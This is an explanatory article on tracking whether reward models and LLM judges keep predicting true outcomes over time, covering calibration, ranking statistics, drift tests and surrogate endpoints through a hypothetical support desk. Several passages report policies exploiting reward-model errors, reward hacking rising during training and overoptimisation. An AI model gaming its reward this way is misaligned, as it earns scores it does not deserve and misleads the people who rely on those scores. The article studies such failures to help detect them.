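# Monitoring whether reward models stay predictive of true outcomes over time

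## Proxies, true outcomes and what it means to stay predictive

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a request and an AI system's answer, then scores the answer's quality. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, to filter training examples, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys all three uses. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy, whether it is still in training or already in service.

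Judges and monitors have related uses. A judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in companies: a judge scores each interaction with the product, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and staff get an alert when the mean falls. A monitor is a model or classifier that flags outputs or behaviour, such as an answer that breaks a safety rule.

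The true outcome is the result that a score should predict. A company with a support assistant, for example, wants its customers' problems solved, and a high score is useful to it only so far as high-scoring answers solve more problems. A proxy is a score that someone uses in place of the true outcome because that outcome is slow, costly or impossible to observe for every item. Some tasks need no learned proxy because a program can run unit tests on code or compare a sum with the known answer. But as Liu and colleagues point out, such checkers need a specification or a reference answer, and most requests come with neither.

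### Why one validation is not enough

Before relying on a proxy, a careful developer validates it by collecting a sample of outputs, determining the true outcome for each, and checking whether the proxy's scores predict those outcomes. The result describes that sample and may be a poor guide to the next one, as clinical researchers have learned over decades of building risk scores. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single validation study a "snapshot" because patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time.

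A clear example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed it through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so predicted risk had gone from about 1.4 times the true rate to about 2.7 times. Over the same decade, the score's ability to rank riskier patients above safer ones showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing overestimate.

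Calling a model "validated" obscures this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that the term is ill defined and implies that a model has met a standard, although many models that have undergone some form of validation still perform poorly.

Reward models call for extra caution because developers keep changing the policies whose answers they score. Liu and colleagues report an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and answers. Accuracy fell to 65.69% when some words in the answers were replaced with random ones, and to 70.29% when the prompts were translated. Random words are a crude disturbance, so these figures show that the model is sensitive to changes in its inputs, but not how much accuracy would fall after a real change of policy.

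Validating a reward model for one use does not establish that it works for another. Benchmarks commonly test whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Zhou and colleagues found that results on such benchmarks correlated weakly or not at all (between −0.4 and 0.4) with the quality of the answers that the same reward models selected from larger batches.

### A support desk in two quarters

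In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers support tickets, and a reward model estimates the probability that each answer solves the customer's problem. The true outcome is whether the ticket stays closed for 30 days. An outcome label is the observed value of that outcome for one ticket. Every quarter the company collects 1,000 outcome labels, ten from each of 100 customers, with different customers each quarter.

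| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Share of tickets solved | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Calibration gap | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn solved ticket has a higher score than a randomly drawn unsolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The calibration gap is the mean score minus the mean outcome over the same items. In quarter 4 the scores implied 780 solved tickets, and 660 stayed closed. The mean score had risen by eight points while the share of solved tickets had fallen by four, so anyone watching only the mean score would have reported an improvement.

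AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the proxy ranks better outcomes above worse ones. Calibration is how closely each score matches the average outcome at that score. A proxy can keep its discrimination while losing calibration, as EuroSCORE did. For example, halving every score would leave AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. A calibration gap of zero, as in quarter 1, does not prove good calibration, because a reward model that scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low by the same amount also has a gap of zero.

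Many reward models are not calibrated in the first place. Developers often train them on pairs of answers, and the standard training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five to every score would leave that objective unchanged, so the absolute level of a score is meaningful only after someone has mapped the scores to probabilities, as the invented company has.

Predictive validity is how well a proxy predicts the true outcome in a stated population and period. Predictive stability is how little that validity varies across periods or conditions. A poor proxy can be very stable, such as one whose AUC is 0.55, barely better than chance, in every quarter.

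Whether a score is valid depends on how it is used, as well as on the stated population and period. In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) borrow from educational testing the principle that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from a score, not to the test itself. The quarter 4 scores might still support the inference that one answer is better than another, but not that 78% of tickets will stay closed.

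The same paper separates validity from reliability, the degree to which a score is free of random error. Noise in either a metric or its reference limits the observed validity, because the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the correlation can be at most 0.72. Noisier outcome labels can therefore make a reward model look worse even when the model has not changed.

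For this and other reasons, the table is not enough to conclude that the reward model has deteriorated. The customers differ between quarters, and ten tickets from one customer probably resemble each other. A drift test, the statistical procedure that checks a proxy for change, has to account for both.

### One item, a ranking, the effect of a change

A reward model can be predictive at three levels, and success at one guarantees little about the others. At the item level, it predicts whether a particular ticket will stay closed. At the ranking level, it predicts which of several assistants solves more tickets. At the change level, it predicts whether more tickets will stay closed if the company rewrites the assistant's instructions and the mean score goes up.

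*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that a judge can agree poorly with individual votes and still rank systems much as people do. Five judges re-graded 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. Every judge had low agreement with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the correlation between the judges' rankings of the nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 but a rank correlation of 0.89, because errors that don't consistently favor particular systems largely cancel over many contests. Claude Opus 5.5, with a kappa of 0.20, reached 0.67. Some of the disagreement on individual contests must come from the voters, because each contest has only one person's vote. With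 nine systems, the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 amounts to four more of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

A high rank correlation can also overstate how good a judge is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on evaluating search systems, points out that the correlation rises when the comparison includes more systems of widely differing quality. People who use judges mostly want to distinguish between a few good systems of similar quality, which is harder.

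Ranking policies is also easier than estimating the level of the true outcome for each one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a mapping from judge scores to trusted labels on one policy and then checked it on four others. The labels came from GPT-5 and served as a gold reward, which is a trusted score that stands in for the true outcome in an experiment. The mapping held for three of the four policies but overestimated the other, which was deliberately built to be unhelpful, by 0.31 on average. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a few fresh labels for every new policy or time window, and making no claims about levels where the mapping fails.

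A reward model that predicts outcomes may still fail to predict the effect of a change. Suppose careful answers tend to be polite and the reward model rewards politeness. Its scores will then predict which tickets stay closed. If the company now instructs the assistant to be more polite, every score may rise even though the assistant solves no more problems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that these two kinds of validity are logically independent. A proxy can fully account for the outcome within every experiment and still carry no information about which changes help, and the reverse can also happen.

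### Calendar time, training steps and versions

A proxy can become less predictive as calendar time passes, as at the support desk, where customers, products and habits change from quarter to quarter. It can also become less predictive as developers optimize for it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives a possible example from HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and point to the sentences that support the answer. Schuff and colleagues collected human ratings of the systems' outputs and correlated them with the official score over a sliding window of twelve months. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and in part negative. The trend is suggestive at best, because only ten real systems had ratings and each window rests on a handful of them. Schuff and colleagues suspect that developers had been building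 systems to raise the official score, which is a likelier cause than the passage of time itself.

A reward model can also become less predictive much faster, within a single training run. During reinforcement learning the policy changes with every update, so its answers may become unfamiliar to the reward model. The relevant check is on-policy, meaning that it uses outputs of the model now in training or deployment. The evidence is mixed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key for all 25,600 samples of each training run and found that the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, with the average reward never above the accuracy. *EvoRS* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking (outputs that earn a score they do not deserve) increased during training on writing tasks under a fixed reward. Questions with an answer key probably leave a policy less room for reward hacking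 than open-ended writing does, though the two experiments differ in too many respects to prove it. Training that exploits a reward model's errors in this way is known as overoptimisation.

Versions change abruptly, and a company that rents a judge from an outside provider may get a new model or scoring prompt without any announcement. Li points out that a falling score is then ambiguous, because the product may have become worse or the judge stricter. If the support company replaced its reward model in quarter 3, the table compares two different proxies, and the lower AUC doesn't show whether either of them has decayed. A date on each label isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the company also needs to record which policy wrote the answer and which version of the reward model scored it.

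### The true outcome is itself a choice

"Stays closed for 30 days" is only one possible definition of a solved ticket. Schultzberg, who also uses a support assistant as his example, defines success as a resolution with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. A ticket that the customer reopens on day 12 succeeds under his definition but fails the 30-day rule. If a human colleague takes over on the first day and fixes the problem for good, the ticket fails his definition but passes the 30-day rule. Both definitions count a ticket as solved when the customer gives up without contacting support again. The longer window catches more failures, but its labels take a month to arrive.

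How an outcome is measured also adds variation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium prediction models. The studies used many different assessment methods and checked patients from once to several times a day, so the reported incidence varied widely. Expert judgements vary too. When seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on 52 of them.

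Convenience can also shape the definition of the outcome. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variables their models predict, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance when judging their own formulation of a problem. This is a hazard for reward models because a team can raise its model's AUC by picking an outcome that is easier to predict.

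What a metric measures can change even when its definition stays the same. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, distinguish a metric from its construct, the quality that the metric should capture but that nobody can observe directly. Their example is the time people spend on an item, which media platforms use as a sign of relevance. Faster connections and devices can alter that time without changing relevance. Users may also adapt to a system or learn to game it. At the support desk, a new button that makes it easier to reopen a ticket would lower the share of tickets that stay closed. The reward model would then look overconfident in quarter 4, even though the answers were as good as before.

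## Statistics that measure how well a proxy predicts

At the support desk, AUC fell by 0.06 between quarters 1 and 4 while the calibration gap rose by 0.12. Other statistics from the same tickets could have stayed flat or improved, because each depends on a different feature of the scores. The score of ticket i is sᵢ, its outcome is yᵢ (1 if solved, 0 if not), and n is the number of tickets with outcome labels.

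### Ranking

Ranking statistics count pairs of items. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better item has the higher score:

pairwise accuracy = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs with a known better item

The two items are usually answers to the same request. AUC instead counts every pair of one solved and one unsolved ticket, whichever customers sent them:

AUC = (pairs with the solved ticket higher + ½ × ties) / (solved tickets × unsolved tickets)

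Kendall's tau also works for outcomes with more than two levels, such as the average human ratings of several systems:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A tau of 0.89 among nine systems means that 34 of the 36 pairs are in the right order.

The choice of which answers to compare can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the assistant solves 90% of the easy half of tickets and 30% of the hard half. A reward model that scores every answer to an easy ticket 0.9 and every answer to a hard ticket 0.3 has an AUC of 0.81 and is perfectly calibrated. But it gives any two answers to the same ticket the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them.

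### Level

The calibration gap, (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ), hides errors in opposite directions, which the calibration slope can reveal. To get the slope, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores:

log-odds of yᵢ = 1 are a + b × log-odds of sᵢ

Ideally, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are not extreme enough.

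Expected calibration error (ECE) needs no regression. The analyst sorts the tickets into bins by score and averages the absolute gap over the bins, weighting each by its number of tickets n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |mean score in bin b − mean outcome in bin b|

ECE is never negative, so sampling noise pushes it up. In a bin of 100 tickets with a true solve rate of 70%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 3.7 percentage points on average. If the company collects fewer labels next quarter, ECE will tend to rise even if the reward model is unchanged.

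Two further statistics respond to both level and ranking, and for both of them lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

log score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. An unsolved ticket with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.30 to the log sum. At a score of 0.99, it adds 0.98 and 4.61, and the log term grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

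Both also depend on how common the outcome is. If a fraction p of tickets gets solved, a model that gives every ticket the score p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). At the support desk, this baseline rose from 0.210 in quarter 1 to 0.224 in quarter 4. Dividing each quarter's Brier score by that quarter's p(1 − p) makes the two quarters easier to compare.

A reward model can do well on one of these statistics and poorly on another. For example, suppose there are 100 tickets in two groups of 50, and the assistant solves 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. Four reward models each give one score to every ticket in the first group and one score to every ticket in the second.

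| Scores for the two groups | AUC | Calibration gap | Calibration slope | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.619 |
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.684 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The second model adds 0.1 to every score from the first, which changes every statistic except AUC. The third is overconfident, but its calibration gap is zero. The fourth does not separate the groups at all, but its calibration gap and ECE are both zero. The Brier and log scores rank the last two models in opposite order.

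### The upper tail

Anyone who uses a proxy to select outputs cares mainly about the highest-scoring items, but these barely affect a statistic averaged over all pairs, such as AUC. If ten typical unsolved tickets from quarter 4 moved to the top of the ranking, AUC would fall only from 0.74 to about 0.72. A developer who kept the ten highest-scoring answers as training examples would then be keeping ten failures.

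The direct measure is the mean outcome of the items that the proxy selects. When a reward model chooses among K answers to each request, this is the average y of the chosen answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, computed it for every K from 1 to 32 on questions with checkable answers. A larger K makes the set of answers more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On a set of coding problems, many reward models began to choose worse answers as K grew. Because the average can change with K, comparisons between periods need to use the same K.

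A second tail statistic is the rate of high scores with poor outcomes. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a reward model that scores predicted videos of robot actions. An item counts as a mismatch if its predicted utility is at least 0.58, its actual utility is at most 0.42, and the two differ by at least 0.20. For each of 384 starting states in a simulator, the reward model could keep an existing action sequence or replace it with one of four alternatives. It replaced 310 sequences, and 23 of the replacements (7.4%) were mismatches.

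In the same experiment, 219 of the 310 replacements were worse than the sequence they replaced, yet mean utility over all the states rose from 0.444 to 0.460 because the improvements were larger than the losses. Kong and colleagues then trained a second model to predict mismatches, and rejected replacements that were risky or had a small predicted advantage. Mean utility stayed at 0.460, but the share of replacements that made things worse fell from 71% to 53%. Robot policies trained on sequences chosen this way succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 74.2% for policies trained on the reward model's unfiltered choices. The comparison used only three training runs per method, so this is modest evidence that the tail rate matters in addition to the mean.

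### A narrow range of quality

Correlations have a weakness that is easy to mistake for decay. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e that of the error. If quality varies by 20 points and the error by 10, r is 0.89. Among items whose quality varies by only 5 points, r is 0.45, although the score still equals quality plus the same error. Statisticians call this range restriction. AUC and Kendall's tau are subject to it too, since items of similar quality are harder to put in order. A support assistant that improves until nearly all its answers are competent can therefore lower its reward model's measured validity without any change in the reward model.

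Under these assumptions, an analyst can predict the correlation at a different spread of quality:

r′ = k r / √(1 − r² + k² r²)

Here k is the new standard deviation of quality divided by the old one. With r = 0.89 and k = 0.25, the formula gives the 0.45 above. If the correlation has fallen further than the formula predicts, the narrower range explains only part of the drop.

Machine translation researchers have relied on automatic metrics since at least 2002, when BLEU appeared. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human reference. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) checks such metrics against human ratings of the competing translation systems. In 2019 its organisers reported correlations as high as 0.9 across all systems, but in seven of 18 language pairs the correlation fell towards zero, or below it, as they narrowed the comparison to the best four.

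This fall in correlation made it look as if the metrics failed on good translations. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) tested this in *Tangled up in BLEU* by calculating the correlation within a fixed-size window of systems, which they moved from the worst systems to the best. They found no consistent link between the quality of the systems in a window and the correlation. In small windows, the correlations were erratic at every quality level. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They concluded that similar quality and small samples could explain much of the fall, and that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics do worse on strong systems.

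The opposite error is more serious, because a few very bad systems can make a useless metric look excellent. Among 22 English–German systems, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but removing two outliers lowered it to −0.01. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of the stronger metric YiSi-1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Mathur and colleagues advise removing outliers before computing the correlation. They identify outliers using the median human rating and the median absolute deviation from it, because the outliers would shift a mean and standard deviation.

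A change in the mix of systems can also look like a change in the metric. Mathur and colleagues cite a review in which Reiter found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016, although BLEU itself hardly changed. They suggest that the correlations were low up to 2012 because the competitions included strong rule-based systems, whose good translations tended to get low BLEU scores. Later competitions had few such systems.

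### Accuracy on a fixed test set and results after training

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test with human voters of whether a reward model with higher pairwise accuracy on a benchmark trains a better policy. Nine popular reward models each scored the same 128,000 answers, which one base policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had written to 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each model's scores to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trained a copy of the base policy on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies blind and cast 12,190 votes.

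Before training, Frick and colleagues had measured the reward models with 12 metrics. Seven used 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 well-known models: pairwise accuracy, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, a correlation of win rates, the Brier score and two measures of confidence. Five used questions with checkable answers: accuracy, AUC and three summaries of the best-of-K curve.

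Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the results after training best, with a correlation of 0.77. The two rank correlations, which measured how well a reward model ranked the 20 models, had almost no relation to those results. For example, on the hard prompts, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.95 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B but an accuracy of 56.6%, the lowest in the table. The policy trained with that reward model did no better than the untrained base. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a lower Spearman correlation, 0.76, but a higher accuracy, 62.1%, and its policy clearly beat the base.

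When Frick and colleagues used a reward model's low category scores instead of its averages, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the results. This is limited evidence against it because Frick and colleagues picked reward models that scored well on RewardBench, which restricts the range of scores and makes the ranking more sensitive to noise. The sample was also very small, at nine reward models. With that few, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and this doesn't account for 0.77 being the best of many candidates.

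Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, obtained more comparisons by simulation. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. Policy regret is the loss from training on the proxy instead of the gold reward. To measure it, Wen and colleagues computed the share of the attainable gain that each policy achieved:

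share = (gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold − gold reward at the start)

The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share when the proxy chose the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Proxies of similar accuracy still led to quite different regrets. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely predicted the share, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06, which makes sense because choosing the best answer to a request depends only on the order of the scores. Random label flips are more regular than the errors of real reward models, so the correlations in practice may well be lower.

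Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, accuracy is 75%, and picking an answer that scores one point higher on the proxy gains half a point of gold reward on average. Some of their pairs fell well off the predicted curve. Accuracy measures how often a proxy is wrong but not where it is wrong, which also affects the damage.

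More accurate judges can train worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that wrote out their reasoning before each verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set at every size. But training on the verdict-only judges' preferences produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger judge used as the gold reward. Similarly, an earlier saved version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

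The verdict-only policies may not have been better. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have tended to pick the same stories as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the verdict-only story in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the verdict-only stories opened with the same line. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set can rank judges differently from a particular gold reward, but it is poor evidence about which kind of judge to use.

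*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why accuracy is only loosely linked to results. It analyses policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version, training pushes an output up or down by its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. A wrong score that stays below the average seldom makes a bad output more likely, and a wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces has little effect.

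Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the policy produces an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 30% of the time and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. Its average reward is −0.44. The push towards an answer is its probability times the gap between its reward and this average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre answer first and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy directly to the excellent one.

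Shang and colleagues used this to define a revised accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ordering when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. They tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and it evidently leaves out much of what makes a reward model useful. The dependence on the policy still matters for monitoring, because if the harm from an error depends on what the policy tends to write, a reward model with constant accuracy can become more or less useful as the policy changes.

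### From validity to stability

Computing any of these statistics in each period and summarising how it varies gives a measure of predictive stability. For example, if the support desk's AUC was 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.74 in the four quarters, it fell by 0.06 between the first quarter and the last.

The difference from baseline is −0.06 in quarter 4. This statistic is easy to explain but depends heavily on the baseline, so an unusually good first quarter makes every later one look like a decline. The worst period is quarter 4, at 0.74. Tracking the minimum suits a company that must avoid even one bad quarter, but the minimum tends to fall as periods accumulate. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.015 and the true value never changes, the lowest of four estimates will be about 0.015 below the true value on average, and the lowest of twelve about 0.024 below. The trend is −0.02 per quarter,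 based on a straight line fitted to the four values. It uses all the periods and suits slow decay, but it can miss a sudden drop followed by a recovery.

The fourth measure is the between-period variance. Estimates differ between quarters even when validity is constant, because each rests on a sample. Subtracting that sampling error leaves an estimate of the real variation:

between-period variance = variance of the period estimates − average squared standard error

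The four AUC values have a variance of 0.00070, or a standard deviation of 0.026. If tickets were independent, the standard error of each AUC would be about 0.015, which is a variance of 0.000225. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves 0.000475, so true AUC varies between quarters with a standard deviation of about 0.022. If tickets from the same customer are alike and the standard error is really 0.025, that estimate falls to 0.009. Underestimating the sampling error therefore makes AUC look less stable than it is. When the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts usually report zero.

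Between-period variance doesn't depend on the order of the periods, so a steady decline can give the same value as random fluctuation, even though the decline is more worrying. The variance is also very imprecise with only four periods. A company with a short history learns more from the individual estimates and their standard errors, and can use a significance test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

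### Matching the statistic to the use

The right statistic depends on the decision that the proxy supports.

| Use of the proxy | Statistic to follow over time |
|---|---|
| Reporting the share of tickets solved | Calibration gap |
| Acting on each ticket's probability, for example handing it to a person below 0.5 | Brier or log score, with the calibration slope |
| Choosing among K answers to one request | Mean outcome of the chosen answers at that K |
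| Filtering training examples by score | Mean outcome and mismatch rate above the threshold |
| Letting outputs through a safety monitor | Rate of bad outputs among those that pass |
| Ranking systems | Kendall's tau among systems of similar quality |
| Supplying the reward in training | Pairwise accuracy in the weakest category, then true outcomes of the policy's own outputs during training |

A proxy with two uses needs a statistic for each. If the support company reports the reward model's mean score to managers and also uses the model to choose the best of four draft replies, it should track the calibration gap for the reports and the solve rate of the chosen replies for the selection. To decide whether to ship a change to the assistant, the company would instead need data on how earlier changes affected both the score and the outcome.

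## Predicting the effect of a change rather than the value of an item

Suppose the support company rewrites its assistant's instructions and wants to know whether the new version solves more tickets. It runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version. The effect of the change on any measure is the mean under the new version minus the mean under the old one. Scores arrive within seconds but outcomes take 30 days, so the company wants to infer the effect on solved tickets from the effect on scores.

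### A change that raises the score and lowers the outcome

In this invented test each version answers 1,000 tickets, and the company counts a score above 0.7 as high.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring answers | 500, of which 400 solved (80%) | 700, of which 420 solved (60%) |
| Low-scoring answers | 500, of which 200 solved (40%) | 300, of which 120 solved (40%) |
| All answers | 600 solved (60%) | 540 solved (54%) |

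Under both versions, high-scoring answers solve tickets more often than low-scoring ones. The correlation between a high score and a solved ticket is 0.41 for the old version and 0.18 for the new one. From the old version to the new, the share of high scores rose by 20 percentage points, but the share of solved tickets fell by six.

This could happen if the new instructions asked for warmer and shorter replies. The warmer tone moved 200 mediocre answers into the high-scoring group without improving them, so 80 of them still solved the ticket. That alone would have left the total at 600. But the shorter replies left out troubleshooting steps that 60 customers needed.

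Medical statisticians call a proxy for the true outcome a surrogate. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so it was approved. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

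*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the missing troubleshooting steps did. The second is whether the association between surrogate and outcome might come from a common cause, as when careful answers also tend to be warm. The third is whether the treatment might move the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it. For example, a change could raise scores on many billing tickets, where a better answer hardly matters, and lower them on a few technical tickets, where it matters a lot.

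### Conditions for relying on the proxy

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy qualifies as a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With Z for the version, S for the score and Y for the outcome, statisticians usually check four criteria:

1. Z affects S.
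2. Z affects Y.
3. S predicts Y.
4. Among items with the same S, Z makes no difference to Y, or P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The support desk's reward model passes the first three but fails the fourth, because high-scoring answers solve 80% of tickets under the old version and 60% under the new one.

Real data rarely show clearly whether a surrogate meets these criteria. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, applied the criteria to two large ovarian cancer trials, with time to disease progression as the surrogate for survival. After adjustment for treatment, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 among patients. Yet the surrogate strictly failed the second criterion, because the treatment's effect on survival was not significant (P = 0.079). This will often happen, because people most want a surrogate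 when the effect on the outcome is hard to detect. The fourth criterion, by contrast, can seem to be met when it is not, because failing to find a remaining effect of treatment does not prove that there is none.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three weaker conditions that together rule out the paradox: higher scores go with better outcomes in both groups, the new version shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, and at every score the new version's outcomes are at least as good as the old one's. The company can check the second condition from scores alone, but checking the others requires outcome labels from the new version, which the proxy was meant to replace.

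The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues introduced, combines several early measures into one forecast. An analyst uses past data to predict the long-term outcome from the early measures and background characteristics, then applies the prediction to everyone in the experiment:

estimated effect = mean predicted outcome under the new version − mean predicted outcome under the old version

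This estimate is unbiased only if the change affects the outcome entirely through the early measures, no unmeasured factor affects both those measures and the outcome, and the relationship between them in the past data still holds in the experiment. At the support desk, an index fitted to the old version predicts a solve rate of 0.80 for a high score and 0.40 for a low one. For the new version, it forecasts a solve rate of 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 68%, a gain of eight points, but the actual rate fell by six points.

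Many practitioners doubt these assumptions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a day to agree on what the industry knows. The specialists expect any index built from observational data to be biased because, for instance, people with more free time are more active both now and six months later. They cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, in which observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

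The standard index also has a problem with changes that stay in place after the test, such as a new assistant that keeps answering tickets, because it estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by projecting the early measures forward one period at a time with the treatment still on. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts.

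### The surrogate index at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index with direct measurement in 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The tests had 1,098 arms, each a new version with its own group of members. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The index was a linear regression that predicted this average from the first 14 daily values. It was fitted either to the same members' data from before the test or to data from a similar test.

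Zhang and colleagues assumed that Netflix would launch any arm with a significantly positive effect. Under this rule, the index and the 63-day measurement led to the same decision in about 95% of cases. Of the arms selected using the index, 79% also had a significantly positive effect at 63 days (the precision). The index identified 65% of all arms with such an effect (the recall). None of the arms selected using the index proved significantly harmful.

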